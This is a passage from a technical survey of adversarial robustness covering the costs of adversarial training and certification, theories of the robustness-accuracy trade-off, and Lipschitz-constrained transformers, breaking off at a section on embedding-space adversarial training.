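Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that an adversarial training step with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary step. Each attack step takes about two-thirds as much compute as an ordinary step because it needs gradients for the image but not for the weights, so ten attack steps are equivalent to about 6.7 ordinary ones. TRADES then trains on both the clean and the attacked image, which brings the total to about 8.7. The total would be at least eleven if each attack step took as much compute as a full training step.

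The extra images increase the computation needed for training. By the formula above, the WideResNet-94-16 took about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations to train. Designers who need a smaller network can compensate with more training computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a network half the best size for a given amount of computation needs only about 10% more training computation to reach the same loss.

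Lipschitz-constrained training needs no attack, so each step takes one forward and one backward pass, plus the work of maintaining the constraint. For LipNeXt, this extra work is at most five matrix multiplications per weight matrix in a typical update, regardless of batch size.

The computation that certified networks require comes mainly from their size and long training. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt would take 17.8 minutes per pass through ImageNet on eight H100 processors, twice as long as the one-billion-parameter version, but its certified accuracy is only 0.9 points higher at a radius of 36/255 and 1.3 points higher at a radius of 1. Prach and Lampert usually trained their much smaller networks for 3,000 passes through the data.

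The shape of a network also affects how much extra parameters improve its certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues varied the width and depth of LipNeXt on 400 ImageNet classes, with a certified radius of 1. At a depth of 32 layers, quadrupling the width raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. At a fixed width, increasing the depth from 8 to 32 layers raised it from 22.4% to 26.2%, but increasing it from 32 to 128 added only 0.6 points. With one billion parameters, 32 layers gave the best result of the five depths they tested.

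### The cost of predictions and certificates

An adversarially trained network runs as fast as an ordinary network of the same design, but its predictions are not certified. Testing one image with AutoAttack takes thousands more passes through the network if it withstands the attack, and the result guarantees nothing about other images.

A Lipschitz-bounded network certifies each prediction in the same forward pass that produces it. This pass takes about as long as an ordinary network's if the Lipschitz-bounded network uses AOL or BCOP layers, and longer if it uses CPL, SLL or frequency-domain layers.

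Randomized smoothing takes far more computation at this stage. Hu and colleagues put it at thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes per image, which is why most studies certify at most 1,000 test images. A Lipschitz-bounded network therefore needs much less computation to certify every input as it arrives, even if the network is several times larger. Randomized smoothing's certificates can also be wrong, usually with a probability below 0.1%.

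## Whether the loss of accuracy is unavoidable

The accuracy gaps in the last section come from particular networks and training methods. Researchers disagree about whether every robust classifier must be less accurate, or whether current methods lose accuracy because they use too little data or networks that are too small. Their explanations predict different effects from adding data, enlarging networks and shrinking the perturbation budget.

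### Weak features that an attacker can reverse

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, even with unlimited data. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature is reliable, equal to y with probability p and to −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

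With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time, and an ordinary classifier will rely on it. But an attacker with an l-infinity budget of 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from every weak feature, which shifts the mean to −0.03y and makes the sign of the average wrong 99.9% of the time. The reliable feature is always 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign.

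With p = 0.95, a classifier that uses only the reliable feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit for every classifier:

robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) × clean error.

At 99% clean accuracy, robust accuracy is at most 19 × 1% = 19%, because the attack makes the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label. On clean inputs, the reliable feature contradicts the weak ones 5% of the time. A classifier that errs on only 1% of all inputs can follow the reliable feature in at most a fifth of these cases. Under attack, the reliable feature is right and contradicts the weak ones 95% of the time. The classifier cannot tell these inputs from the clean contradictory ones, so it gets at most a fifth of them right, and 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%. In the remaining 5% of cases, all the features indicate the wrong label. The classifier could get some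 of these right by making some of its errors on clean inputs where the features agree, but it would lose more robust accuracy than it gained.

The same threshold appears in linear classifiers. A weight w on a feature that agrees with the label by η on average adds |w|η to the average margin, while an attack with budget ε removes |w|ε, so adversarial training drops features whose η is below ε. Tsipras and colleagues saw this in linear classifiers trained to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose correlation with the label fell below a threshold, while ordinary training used even very weakly correlated ones. They also trained ordinary classifiers on subsets of the most strongly correlated pixels, and found that expanding the subset to include weaker pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness.

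In deep networks, the loss of accuracy grew with the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 92.2% after ordinary training, 89.6% after adversarial training with an l-infinity budget of 2/255, and 79.6% with a budget of 8/255. On MNIST, adversarial training with an l2 budget of 0.5 did not reduce clean accuracy, which was 99.4%, compared with 99.3% after ordinary training.

People appear to be a counterexample to the claim that robustness reduces accuracy on photographs, since small perturbations rarely change what they see. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. A robust classifier that matched the best accuracy on unperturbed images would refute this explanation for that dataset. The explanation would gain support if the accuracy gap between robust and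 ordinary classifiers levelled off above zero as training data grew.

### Distances between classes

Yang and colleagues argue that real images differ from this construction because images of different classes are far apart. They measured the l-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

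| Dataset | From training images | From test images | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| ImageNet subset | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

These figures leave out a few duplicate images with conflicting labels and a few very noisy ones. Every distance is more than twice the budget, so the balls around images of different classes do not overlap.

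Yang and colleagues then proved that a robust and perfectly accurate classifier exists whenever the classes are at least 2r apart. Let Dᵢ(x) be the distance from x to the nearest image of class i, counting every image that can occur, and let the classifier choose the class with the smallest distance. Move an image x of class y by less than r, to x′. Its distance from its own class is then

D_y(x′) ≤ ‖x′ − x‖ < r.

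For any other class j, the triangle inequality gives

D_j(x′) ≥ D_j(x) − ‖x′ − x‖ > 2r − r = r.

If no two CIFAR-10 images of different classes could be closer than 0.212, an attack with a budget of 0.031 would leave an image within 0.031 of its own class, y, and at least 0.181 from every other. Class y would still be the nearest, so a classifier that picks the nearest class would not change its prediction. The distance Dᵢ from an image to each class i is also 1-Lipschitz, like the distance to the decision boundary that Béthune and colleagues used in their existence proof.

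The theorem requires the separation to hold for all images that can occur, and distances within a dataset are weak evidence of that. A finite sample from the construction of Tsipras and colleagues would easily pass the same test. With 10,000 weak features, two independent examples almost always differ by several units in at least one feature. Among 50,000 examples, the closest pair would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, although a budget of only 0.06 is enough for the attack. When Yang and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, the smallest distance between training images with different labels was still 0.125, about four times the budget, even though no classifier can predict random labels on new images.

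Separation therefore shows that a robust classifier can fit a given set of images, but not that training can produce one that works on new images. Yang and colleagues demonstrated such a fit by including the test images in training. Their networks had at least 99.9% accuracy under attack on the test sets of MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10.

They conclude that poor generalization causes the accuracy loss. With normal adversarial training on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was 93.5% on training images and 43.5% on test images, a gap of 50 points. The gap in clean accuracy was 16 points, compared with 6 for ordinary training. To narrow these gaps, they used dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step. The table gives results in percent without and with dropout, from a single run each.

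| Dataset and training | Clean | Under PGD | Training–test gap under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, adversarial training | 91.7 → 93.1 | 54.2 → 57.9 | 25.7 → 6.5 |
| SVHN, TRADES, β = 3 | 91.9 → 94.1 | 54.4 → 62.4 | 33.3 → 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 83.5 → 85.2 | 43.5 → 43.1 | 49.9 → 44.1 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES, β = 6 | 84.5 → 84.7 | 48.6 → 52.3 | 42.7 → 26.5 |

Dropout helped in most cases, but much of the narrowing of the gap between training and test accuracy came from lower training accuracy. For adversarial training on SVHN, the gap shrank by 19 points, and only 4 of those came from better test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the adversarially trained network's average local slope near the test images from 26.2 to 31.6, but lowered the TRADES network's from 13.1 to 8.1. Every robust CIFAR-10 network remained at least 7 points below the ordinarily trained network in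 clean accuracy.

If poor generalization causes the loss of clean accuracy, the loss should disappear as robust accuracy on test images approaches robust accuracy on training images. If the loss remained after the two became equal, that would be evidence against this explanation.

### How correct extra examples can hurt

Adversarial training makes a network less accurate on clean images, which is surprising because the altered images it adds have correct labels. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues use linear regression with three features to explain how this can happen. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the only training example has features (0, 0, 1) and output 1. The learning method picks the smallest weights that fit this example, which are (0, 0, 1).

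If we now add a correct example, the input (1, 1, 0) with output 1, the smallest weights that fit both examples are (½, ½, 1). This moves the first weight closer to its true value and the second further away. If the second input varies much more than the first, the change makes predictions worse. With independent inputs whose average squares are 1 and 9, the mean squared error rises from 1 to ¼ + 9/4 = 2.5. The added example would not increase the error if the two inputs varied equally, or if there were enough examples to determine every weight.

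Unlabelled data can prevent the damage, because it can be used to estimate which inputs vary most. Robust self-training, in its original form, first trains an ordinary network and uses it to label extra images, then trains a robust network on both sets. In the example, this amounts to fitting the added example while changing the original predictions as little as possible on typical inputs. This gives the weights (0.9, 0.1, 1) and an error of only 0.1. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that for noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled inputs, this method never increases the clean error, and its robust error equals its clean error.

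On CIFAR-10, they used 500,000 unlabelled images and a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. The figures are percentages.

| Training | Clean | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary with self-training | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Adversarial | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| Adversarial with self-training | 91.8 | 58.5 |
| TRADES | 84.0 | 55.4 |
| TRADES with self-training | 89.7 | 63.1 |

In a comparison of networks trained on the same images, self-training reduced the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training from 7.9 points to 4.6. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts raised clean accuracy slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%, and raised accuracy under attack from 0.2% to 73.9%.

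If this explanation is right, the accuracy gap should close as the training set grows, and Raghunathan and colleagues found that it did shrink on CIFAR-10 as they added labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues found nearly the opposite. In their experiments, adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy when there were few images, especially on MNIST, and the loss appeared as the training set grew. Both results could be right, because in a model that Min and colleagues analysed in 2020, the gap for small perturbations first widens with more data and then closes. The two experiments may have covered different parts of such a curve, since they used different networks and perturbation budgets.

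Training on much larger datasets would distinguish between the explanations. With enough data, the gap should fall to zero if a shortage of data causes it, but not if it arises as in the construction of Tsipras and colleagues. The evidence so far is incomplete. Bartoldson and colleagues added generated images, which narrowed the gap without closing it, but such images are an imperfect substitute for real ones.

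### A problem where robustness cannot be learned

A robust classifier may exist but be impossible to find from a realistic amount of data. Prach and Lampert proved this by constructing a family of two-class problems for any number of training examples, n. Each input has d = ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7 numbers. The first d − 1 are +1 or −1 at random, and a fixed table, which can be chosen arbitrarily, assigns a label to each combination of them. The last number is the label multiplied by a tiny constant, such as 0.001.

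Learning an accurate classifier is easy, because the sign of the last number always gives the right label. A perfectly robust classifier also exists. It ignores the last number and looks up the signs of the other numbers in the table, and no change smaller than 1 can flip those signs. But the learner is not given the table. An attacker can erase the last number with a change of 0.001, which leaves only the other numbers. If their combination of signs was not in the training data, the learner can do no better than chance.

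For n = 50,000, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, d is 23 and the table has 2²², or about 4.2 million, entries, of which the training examples cover at most 1.2%. Averaged over all possible tables, robust accuracy is therefore at most 1.2% + ½ × 98.8% = 50.6%, barely better than chance. Doubling the data would raise this limit to only 51.2%.

Prach and Lampert also proved that a robust classifier can always be learned from enough data if one exists and the inputs have a limited range. If some classifier is robust to l-infinity changes of size m on inputs between 0 and 1, a nearest-neighbour classifier reaches 99% robust accuracy at m/2 with 37 × ⌈1/m⌉^d examples, where d is the number of input dimensions and the brackets mean rounding up. For CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, this number has about 3,700 digits. The guarantee is useless in practice, but real images may need far fewer examples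 because their labels are not arbitrary.

To see how closely CIFAR-10 resembles the construction, Prach and Lampert used principal component analysis, which ranks directions in the data by how much the images vary along them. Removing the 512 directions with the most variation left only about 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network trained on what remained still reached about 85% test accuracy. A network using only the last 1,024 directions, which hold 0.02% of the variance, reached 39%, compared with 10% for chance. Like the tiny last number in the construction, these directions predict the label, but a small change to the image can erase the information they hold.

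The directions with the most variation were much less useful for classifying test images. The first 16 account for about 72% of the variance, and 1-Lipschitz networks could fit the training images robustly from them. But an ordinary network using them reached only 43% accuracy on test images. When the input contained these 16 directions and the low-variance ones, without those in between, ordinary training reached 86% test accuracy, while 1-Lipschitz training reached a certified accuracy of only 35%.

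The experiments confirm that CIFAR-10 has useful features too small for a robust classifier to rely on. This is equally consistent with a shortage of data, where the large features could give full accuracy if there were enough data, and with the construction of Tsipras and colleagues, where they could not. Certified accuracy rises steadily by about 5 points each time the data doubles, which favours a shortage of data, though a much milder one than in the theorem, where doubling hardly helps. A limit inherent in the data would become more likely if the gains stopped well below ordinary accuracy, even with larger networks.

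### The law of robustness

A network may also be too small to fit its training data smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of a network with p parameters, trained on n examples of d numbers each. Let σ² be the noise level, the part of the squared error that no prediction can remove because the label is partly random. If the average squared error on the training examples is σ² − t for some t > 0, then, ignoring constants and logarithms,

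Lipschitz constant ≥ (t/σ) · √(nd/p).

The bound assumes that the labels contain some noise, that the network's output depends smoothly on parameters of moderate size, and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry. Isoperimetry means that any L-Lipschitz function is almost constant on the inputs. The probability that the function differs from its average by more than s is at most 2·exp(−ds²/(2cL²)), for a constant c. High-dimensional Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere both satisfy this condition, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.

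The idea of the proof is easiest to follow for random labels of +1 and −1. An L-Lipschitz function is almost constant, so it can be near at most one of the two values on a large share of the inputs. It is near the other with probability at most about exp(−d/L²). The chance that a function chosen in advance fits n random labels is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ noticeably different functions. For one of them to be likely to fit, p must be at least about nd/L², so L must be at least about √(nd/p).

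For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. By the formula, a network that fits the noise needs a Lipschitz constant of order 55 if it has 50,000 parameters, and of order 10 if it has 1.5 million. The constant can be near 1 only if the network has about 154 million parameters. Bubeck and Sellke also showed that the bound is essentially the best possible. A function that places a smooth bump at each training point needs n(d + 1) parameters, and its Lipschitz constant does not grow with n or d.

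Images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, so the relevant d is uncertain. Bubeck and Sellke assume an effective dimension of 15 to 150 for MNIST and estimate that robust networks need 1 to 10 million parameters. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimate 10 to 100 billion parameters, more than any robust network in the last section has. They call these comparisons highly speculative. They also cite a measured effective dimension of about 40 for ImageNet. With that value and their count of 14 million images, a robust network would need only 560 million parameters.

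The law also barely constrains robustness at the small radii that researchers usually certify, because it assumes data scaled to a typical length of about 1. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so images typically lie about 0.25 × 55.4 ≈ 14 from the average image. A function that outputs +1 or −1 at the training images and keeps its sign within 36/255 of each can have a slope of 7 on the pixel scale, or about 100 after rescaling. The formula then requires only 154 million / 100² ≈ 15,000 parameters, fewer than the number of training images. The requirement of nd parameters applies to robustness over distances comparable to those between images.

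Later work has clarified the constants and assumptions. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) states the bound with an explicit factor of 1/512. For Gaussian data with the dimensions of CIFAR-10, p = n and t = 0.1, the minimum slope it guarantees is at most 0.1 × 55.4 / 512 ≈ 0.01, so the law shows how slopes scale, not how large they are. Peter also extends the law to data with heavier tails, but the guarantee weakens to order n√d/p for networks with many more parameters than examples. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes the assumption about the data and obtains a bound of order n^(1/d), which is 1.004 for CIFAR-10 and hardly restricts the slope. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) derives a requirement of order nd for classifiers that combine low training error with stable predictions. *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep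 random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) describes the question as open for slopes in norms other than l2.

The law concerns training error, so it does not apply to a network that avoids fitting the noise. Bubeck and Sellke suggest stopping training once the error reaches the noise level, which is consistent with the success of early stopping against robust overfitting. Adding parameters does not guarantee low sensitivity. Peter cites a 2023 analysis by Bombari and colleagues in which one type of model stayed sensitive however many parameters it had.

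Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to robust accuracy on new data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, give a partial answer for squared error. If a function has Lipschitz constant L, moving an input by up to r changes its output by at most Lr, so

robust training error ≤ (√(clean training error) + Lr)².

The robust test error is always at least the noise level σ². If σ² = 0.25, the clean training error is 0.09 and Lr = 0.1, then the robust training error is at most (0.3 + 0.1)² = 0.16, while the robust test error is at least 0.25. A smooth network that fits noise must therefore have a gap between robust training and test error, which is at least 0.09 in this example.

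More and colleagues then ask how large L must be for such a fit. Over all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, the bound stays of order n^(1/d), whatever the radius r. When they consider only functions with a small robust error, the bound depends on r. Neither result involves the number of parameters, so the follow-up does not show that larger networks generalize better under attack. It also includes no experiments.

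The theorem could be true even if network size does not explain the present loss of accuracy. If small networks could not fit their training images robustly but larger ones could, that would be evidence that size is the cause. On CIFAR-10, Prach and Lampert's 1-Lipschitz network fitted its training images robustly but did poorly on new ones, which is evidence against that explanation.

### Perturbations that change the correct label

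All these arguments treat the original label as correct throughout the ball. If a change within the budget makes a cat look like a dog to people, a classifier that agrees with them must change its answer, and the robustness test counts this as an error. If 10% of test images can be changed in this way, a classifier that always agrees with people has a robust accuracy of at most 90%. Scoring higher requires the excessive insensitivity that Tramèr and colleagues found in some robust networks.

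In the analysis by Min and colleagues, perturbations large enough to change the correct answer cause an accuracy loss that persists with infinite data. Tsipras and colleagues note that l-infinity changes of 0.125 can change the true class of a CIFAR-10 image, which would make training against them impossible. That budget is also more than half of 0.212, the smallest distance between images of different classes, so the allowed perturbations of some images from different classes overlap, and no classifier can be robust on all of those images.

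The problem can still arise at smaller budgets even when the images in a dataset are separated, because an image can lie close to one outside the dataset that people would label differently. At the usual budget of 8/255, Bartoldson and colleagues counted 727 attacked images as invalid, and these come from 7.3% of the CIFAR-10 test set. A classifier that followed human judgement would therefore score below about 93%, roughly in line with their predicted plateau.

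Having people label attacked images at several budgets would test how much this matters. If networks failed mainly on images that people also mislabel, the test itself would be limiting accuracy. In the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, however, 1,902 of the network's 2,629 failures were on images that remained valid, so ambiguous labels accounted for only 28%. Ambiguous labels account for even less of the accuracy that Lipschitz-bounded networks lose at the much smaller certified radius of 36/255.

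## Transformers and language models

The certificates described so far require every layer to have a finite Lipschitz constant. Language models are transformers, and dot-product attention, the layer that distinguishes transformers from other networks, doesn't have one. Some researchers have redesigned attention to give it a finite constant, while others use adversarial training, which doesn't require one.

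### Why attention can be arbitrarily steep

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector xᵢ. An attention layer replaces each vector with a weighted average:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ V xⱼ.

Self-attention maps each input vector xᵢ to the weighted sum Σⱼ PᵢⱼVxⱼ. The weights Pᵢⱼ come from applying softmax over j to the scores (Qxᵢ) · (Kxⱼ) / √k, so they are positive and add up to 1 for each i. Q, K and V are learned matrices, and k is the dimension of the vectors Qxᵢ. A linear layer has fixed weights, but in attention the input determines both the weights and the values they multiply, so the output can become more sensitive to small changes as the input gets larger.

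Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this growth has no limit. Two tokens are enough to show it. Let each token be a single number, 0 for one and c for the other, and let Q, K, V and k all equal 1. The token at 0 has a score of 0 with both tokens, so each weight is ½ and its output is c/2. Moving this token slightly changes its score with the other token in proportion to c, and the weight that changes then multiplies c again. The slope of the output is

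c²/4 + ½.

The slope is 1.5 at c = 2, 25.5 at c = 10 and about 2,500 at c = 100. At c = 10, moving the token from 0 to 0.1 raises its output from 5 to about 7.3. No finite Lipschitz constant holds for every value of c.

### Scores based on distance

Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with the negative squared distance between the two tokens, after multiplying both by the same learned matrix. In the example, the other token's weight becomes 1/(1 + exp(c²)), so a distant token has almost no influence. The slope never exceeds about 1.3 and approaches 1 as c grows.

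This version of attention is Lipschitz only if Q and K are equal, which makes the layer somewhat less flexible. The bound on its Lipschitz constant also grows with the number of tokens n, roughly as √n · log n in the l2 norm and as log n in the l-infinity norm.

Kim and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy by training small transformers to predict the next character of English text. The table gives the test loss (lower is better) at a fixed learning rate.

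| Attention | 2 layers | 8 layers | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 1.061 | 1.017 | 1.017 with 8 layers |
| Distance | 1.168 | 1.024 | 1.008 with 12 layers |
| Distance, divided by its bound | 1.246 | 1.079 | 1.029 with 16 layers |

Dot-product attention failed to train with more than 10 layers, while both distance-based versions trained stably with 18. On this small task, the main effect of the constraint was that the network needed more layers to reach a similar loss.

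### Bounded inputs

Most transformers limit the inputs to attention by first rescaling each token's vector in a normalization layer. If every vector has length at most R, dot-product attention has a finite Lipschitz constant. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that for a fixed R this constant grows at most in proportion to √n, where n is the number of tokens. It can grow this fast when all n tokens attend almost entirely to the same token. Moving that token by one unit then moves each of the n outputs by about one unit, for a total l2 distance of about √n. If all the tokens are identical and the value matrix V is the identity, the local Lipschitz constant is 1 for any n.

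Castin and colleagues measured the slope of attention layers in BERT and GPT-2, two early language models, on extracts of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. The slope grew roughly as n^(1/4), where n is the number of tokens, so it doubled when the text was 16 times as long. On inputs constructed to be difficult, it grew as √n, which would quadruple it over the same increase in length. These inputs were vectors fed directly into the attention layer, so there may be no text that produces them. In the pretrained GPT-2, however, the slope sometimes grew faster than √n even on real text, apparently because longer extracts also had larger token vectors.

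A bound independent of n also exists, but it grows exponentially with R². For BERT and GPT-2, the exponential factor is around 10⁸⁷ or more, and dividing the layer's output by such a number would erase the signal. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) therefore uses local Lipschitz constants of individual attention blocks, which provide no guarantee over all inputs.

### Replacing the normalization layer

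Normalization can itself magnify small differences in its input. The most common form, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.001, the division magnifies small differences by 1,000. *LipsFormer* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that this magnification has no limit as the standard deviation approaches zero. Software usually adds a small constant, such as 10⁻⁵, to the variance, which still allows magnification by about 316.

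LipsFormer, an image transformer, replaces layer normalization with a step that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Without the division, the inputs to attention can become large, so the attention layer rescales its query, key and value vectors to a length of at most 1. LipsFormer also multiplies the output of each residual block by a small factor, initially 0.1 or 0.2, before adding it to the block's input. A version with these changes reached 82.7% accuracy on ImageNet without the usual gradual increase in the learning rate at the start of training.

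To make training stable, Qi and colleagues limited the Lipschitz constant, but only at the start. Their bound for attention is proportional to 1/√ε, where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero when a vector is rescaled. The published code sets ε to 0, and the bound has no finite value at that setting.

### Enforcing a bound throughout training

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, kept every weight matrix below a chosen norm during the whole of training. They removed LayerNorm and divided the attention scores by k instead of √k. With N residual connections, each one computes a weighted average, as in Parseval networks:

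(1 − 1/N) · x + (1/N) · block(x).

The size of a change was measured as the largest root mean square (RMS) of the entries in any token vector. The matching norm for a weight matrix is a rescaled spectral norm.

The choice of optimizer made a large difference. AdamW, a standard optimizer, sets no limit on how much one update can raise a matrix's spectral norm. Muon, a newer one, brings all the singular values of each update close to 1 and multiplies the result by the learning rate η, so one update can raise the norm by at most about η. Weight decay of strength λ shrinks the matrix by a fraction λη at each step. A matrix of norm w therefore ends the step with a norm of at most

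(1 − λη)w + η,

which equals w when w = 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, a matrix that starts below a norm of 10 stays below it. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) multiplies these limits over all layers to bound how fast a network's margin can change. Weight decay is essential to the argument, because under Muon without it, spectral norms drift upwards during training, as Lion, Hübler and colleagues (2026), in *Muown*, note.

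Weight decay shrinks every singular value by the same proportion. Newhouse and colleagues designed an alternative, the spectral soft cap, which mainly shrinks the large ones. It replaces each singular value s with t = s − αs³, then replaces t with t + αt³. At α = 0.1, a singular value of 1 falls to 0.973, while one of 0.2 falls by only 0.00001. They proved that for any learning rate, some α exactly offsets the most a Muon update can add.

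In tests on about 1,600 small image networks and 800 small transformers, the Muon optimizer reached a lower loss at a lower Lipschitz bound than AdamW did, both with weight decay and with spectral normalization.

### Results on text

A transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2 correctly predicted 60% of the characters in held-out Shakespeare text. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger published baseline that was trained for longer, though Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. Their best loss was 1.20, with a bound of about 6.

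They then trained transformers with 145 million parameters on internet text. Accuracy here is the share of next tokens the model predicts correctly. The last column gives the largest activation in the network on a sample of text.

| Model | Largest weight norm allowed | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy (%) | Loss | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No limit | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4 | 3.280 | 148,480 |
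| LipsFormer design | No limit | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1 | 4.130 | 61 |
| Spectral normalization | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2 | 5.047 | 14 |
| Spectral soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5 | 3.567 | 292 |
| Spectral normalization | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5 | 3.280 | 160 |

At a Lipschitz bound of 10, the model's loss of 5.047 means that it typically gives the correct next token a probability of 0.6%, compared with 3.8% for the baseline. Matching the baseline required four times as much training text and a bound of 10²⁶⁴. The constrained models trained stably without LayerNorm or the other usual stabilizers, but the same design diverged when the constraints were removed.

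The bound grows so large because the layers' factors multiply, so even factors slightly above 1 compound. If both matrices in a feed-forward block have a norm of 16, the block's constant can be 256. With 24 residual connections, the weighted average then multiplies the network's bound by (23 + 256)/24, or about 11.6. Twelve such blocks contribute a factor of about 6 × 10¹². Attention contributes far more, because its bound grows with the square of the size of its inputs, and the limit on that size also rises from layer to layer.

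The bounds are also slightly inexact. Spectral normalization used only two rounds of power iteration, and the matrices' norms exceeded their limit by around 10%, so a valid bound has to use the actual norms. The formula for feed-forward blocks also divides by 1.1289, which the activation function already does. Correcting this would raise the bound by about 6% for weight norms of 1.

### What the bound says about sensitivity

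A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to be a useful guarantee, but as with other product bounds, the true slope may be many orders of magnitude lower. Newhouse and colleagues point to the small activations as a sign that the network operates far from the worst case. However, small activations do not imply small slopes. For example, sin(1000x) stays between −1 and 1, but its slope reaches 1,000. Jacobian norms measured on real text would be more direct evidence.

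Accuracy at a given bound can also be misleading. Dividing the final scores of the most accurate constrained model by 10²⁶³ would reduce its bound to 10 and, in exact arithmetic, leave its accuracy at 39.5%. But its loss would be much worse, because all tokens would have nearly equal probabilities. The loss is therefore a better measure of how much the constraint harms the model's predictions.

Even a bound of 10 barely limits the effect of changing a word. In this model, each token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the input, has an RMS of at most 1. Replacing a token with one whose embedding is perpendicular can therefore change the input by as much as 1.4, and the bound then allows the scores to change by 14. The scores have an RMS of at most about 8, so two sets of scores can't differ by more than about 16 even without the bound. The bound does limit the effect of small changes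 to the embeddings, but edits to text don't produce changes that small.

Newhouse and colleagues tested robustness to attack only on two small fully connected networks for CIFAR-10, both with a clean accuracy of about 45%. The network trained with Muon and the soft cap had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, compared with 7,618.8 for the one trained with AdamW and weight decay. On 2,000 test images, the accuracy of the network with the lower bound fell more slowly as the l2 budget of the attack grew. Its confidence was lower on clean images but also fell more slowly. Because the networks differed in both optimizer and constraint, the test does not separate the two effects, and its result may not carry over to transformers. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

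### What Lipschitz transformers can represent

The low accuracy at small bounds raises the question of whether Lipschitz transformers are too limited to represent the functions that language requires. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, studied a design that extends the residual layers of CPL to attention. For a token x and a surrounding text, or context, of tokens y, the layer computes

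x − η · (weighted average of Ay),

where A is a learned matrix and the weights come from the softmax of x · Ay. The slope of the weighted average with respect to x is the covariance of the vectors Ay, which corresponds to the c²/4 in the two-token example. Here the layer subtracts it. If η is at most 2 divided by the largest possible ‖Ay‖², the eigenvalues of the layer's Jacobian lie between −1 and 1. With context tokens at 0 and 10 and A = 1, η can be at most 0.02, and the slope at x = 0 is 1 − 0.02 × 25 = 0.5.

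The main theorem concerns single-output functions that are 1-Lipschitz in the token x and C-Lipschitz in the context, for a chosen constant C. On a bounded set of inputs, transformers of this kind can approximate any such function as closely as desired while obeying the same two limits. The result holds for a context of any length.

The theorem represents the context as a distribution of tokens and measures changes by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that tokens have to move. In a text of 1,000 tokens, moving one token by a distance of 5 changes the distribution by at most 0.005. If that move replaces a word with "not" and has to change the output by 1, the Lipschitz constant C must be at least 200. If C is small, changing one word in a long text can have only a small effect on the transformer's output.

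The theorem has the same limits as the earlier theorems by Murari and colleagues, including the restriction to a single output, so it does not cover a language model that outputs one score per token. The largest safe η also depends on the range of inputs that reach each layer, which Furuya and colleagues say is difficult to estimate.

### Adversarial training in embedding and activation space

The usual attack in adversarial training, PGD, does not work directly on text, because no word lies a small step away from another. Searching over actual words takes much more computation, because the attack has to try many replacements. Training methods therefore often perturb the embeddings e(x) instead:

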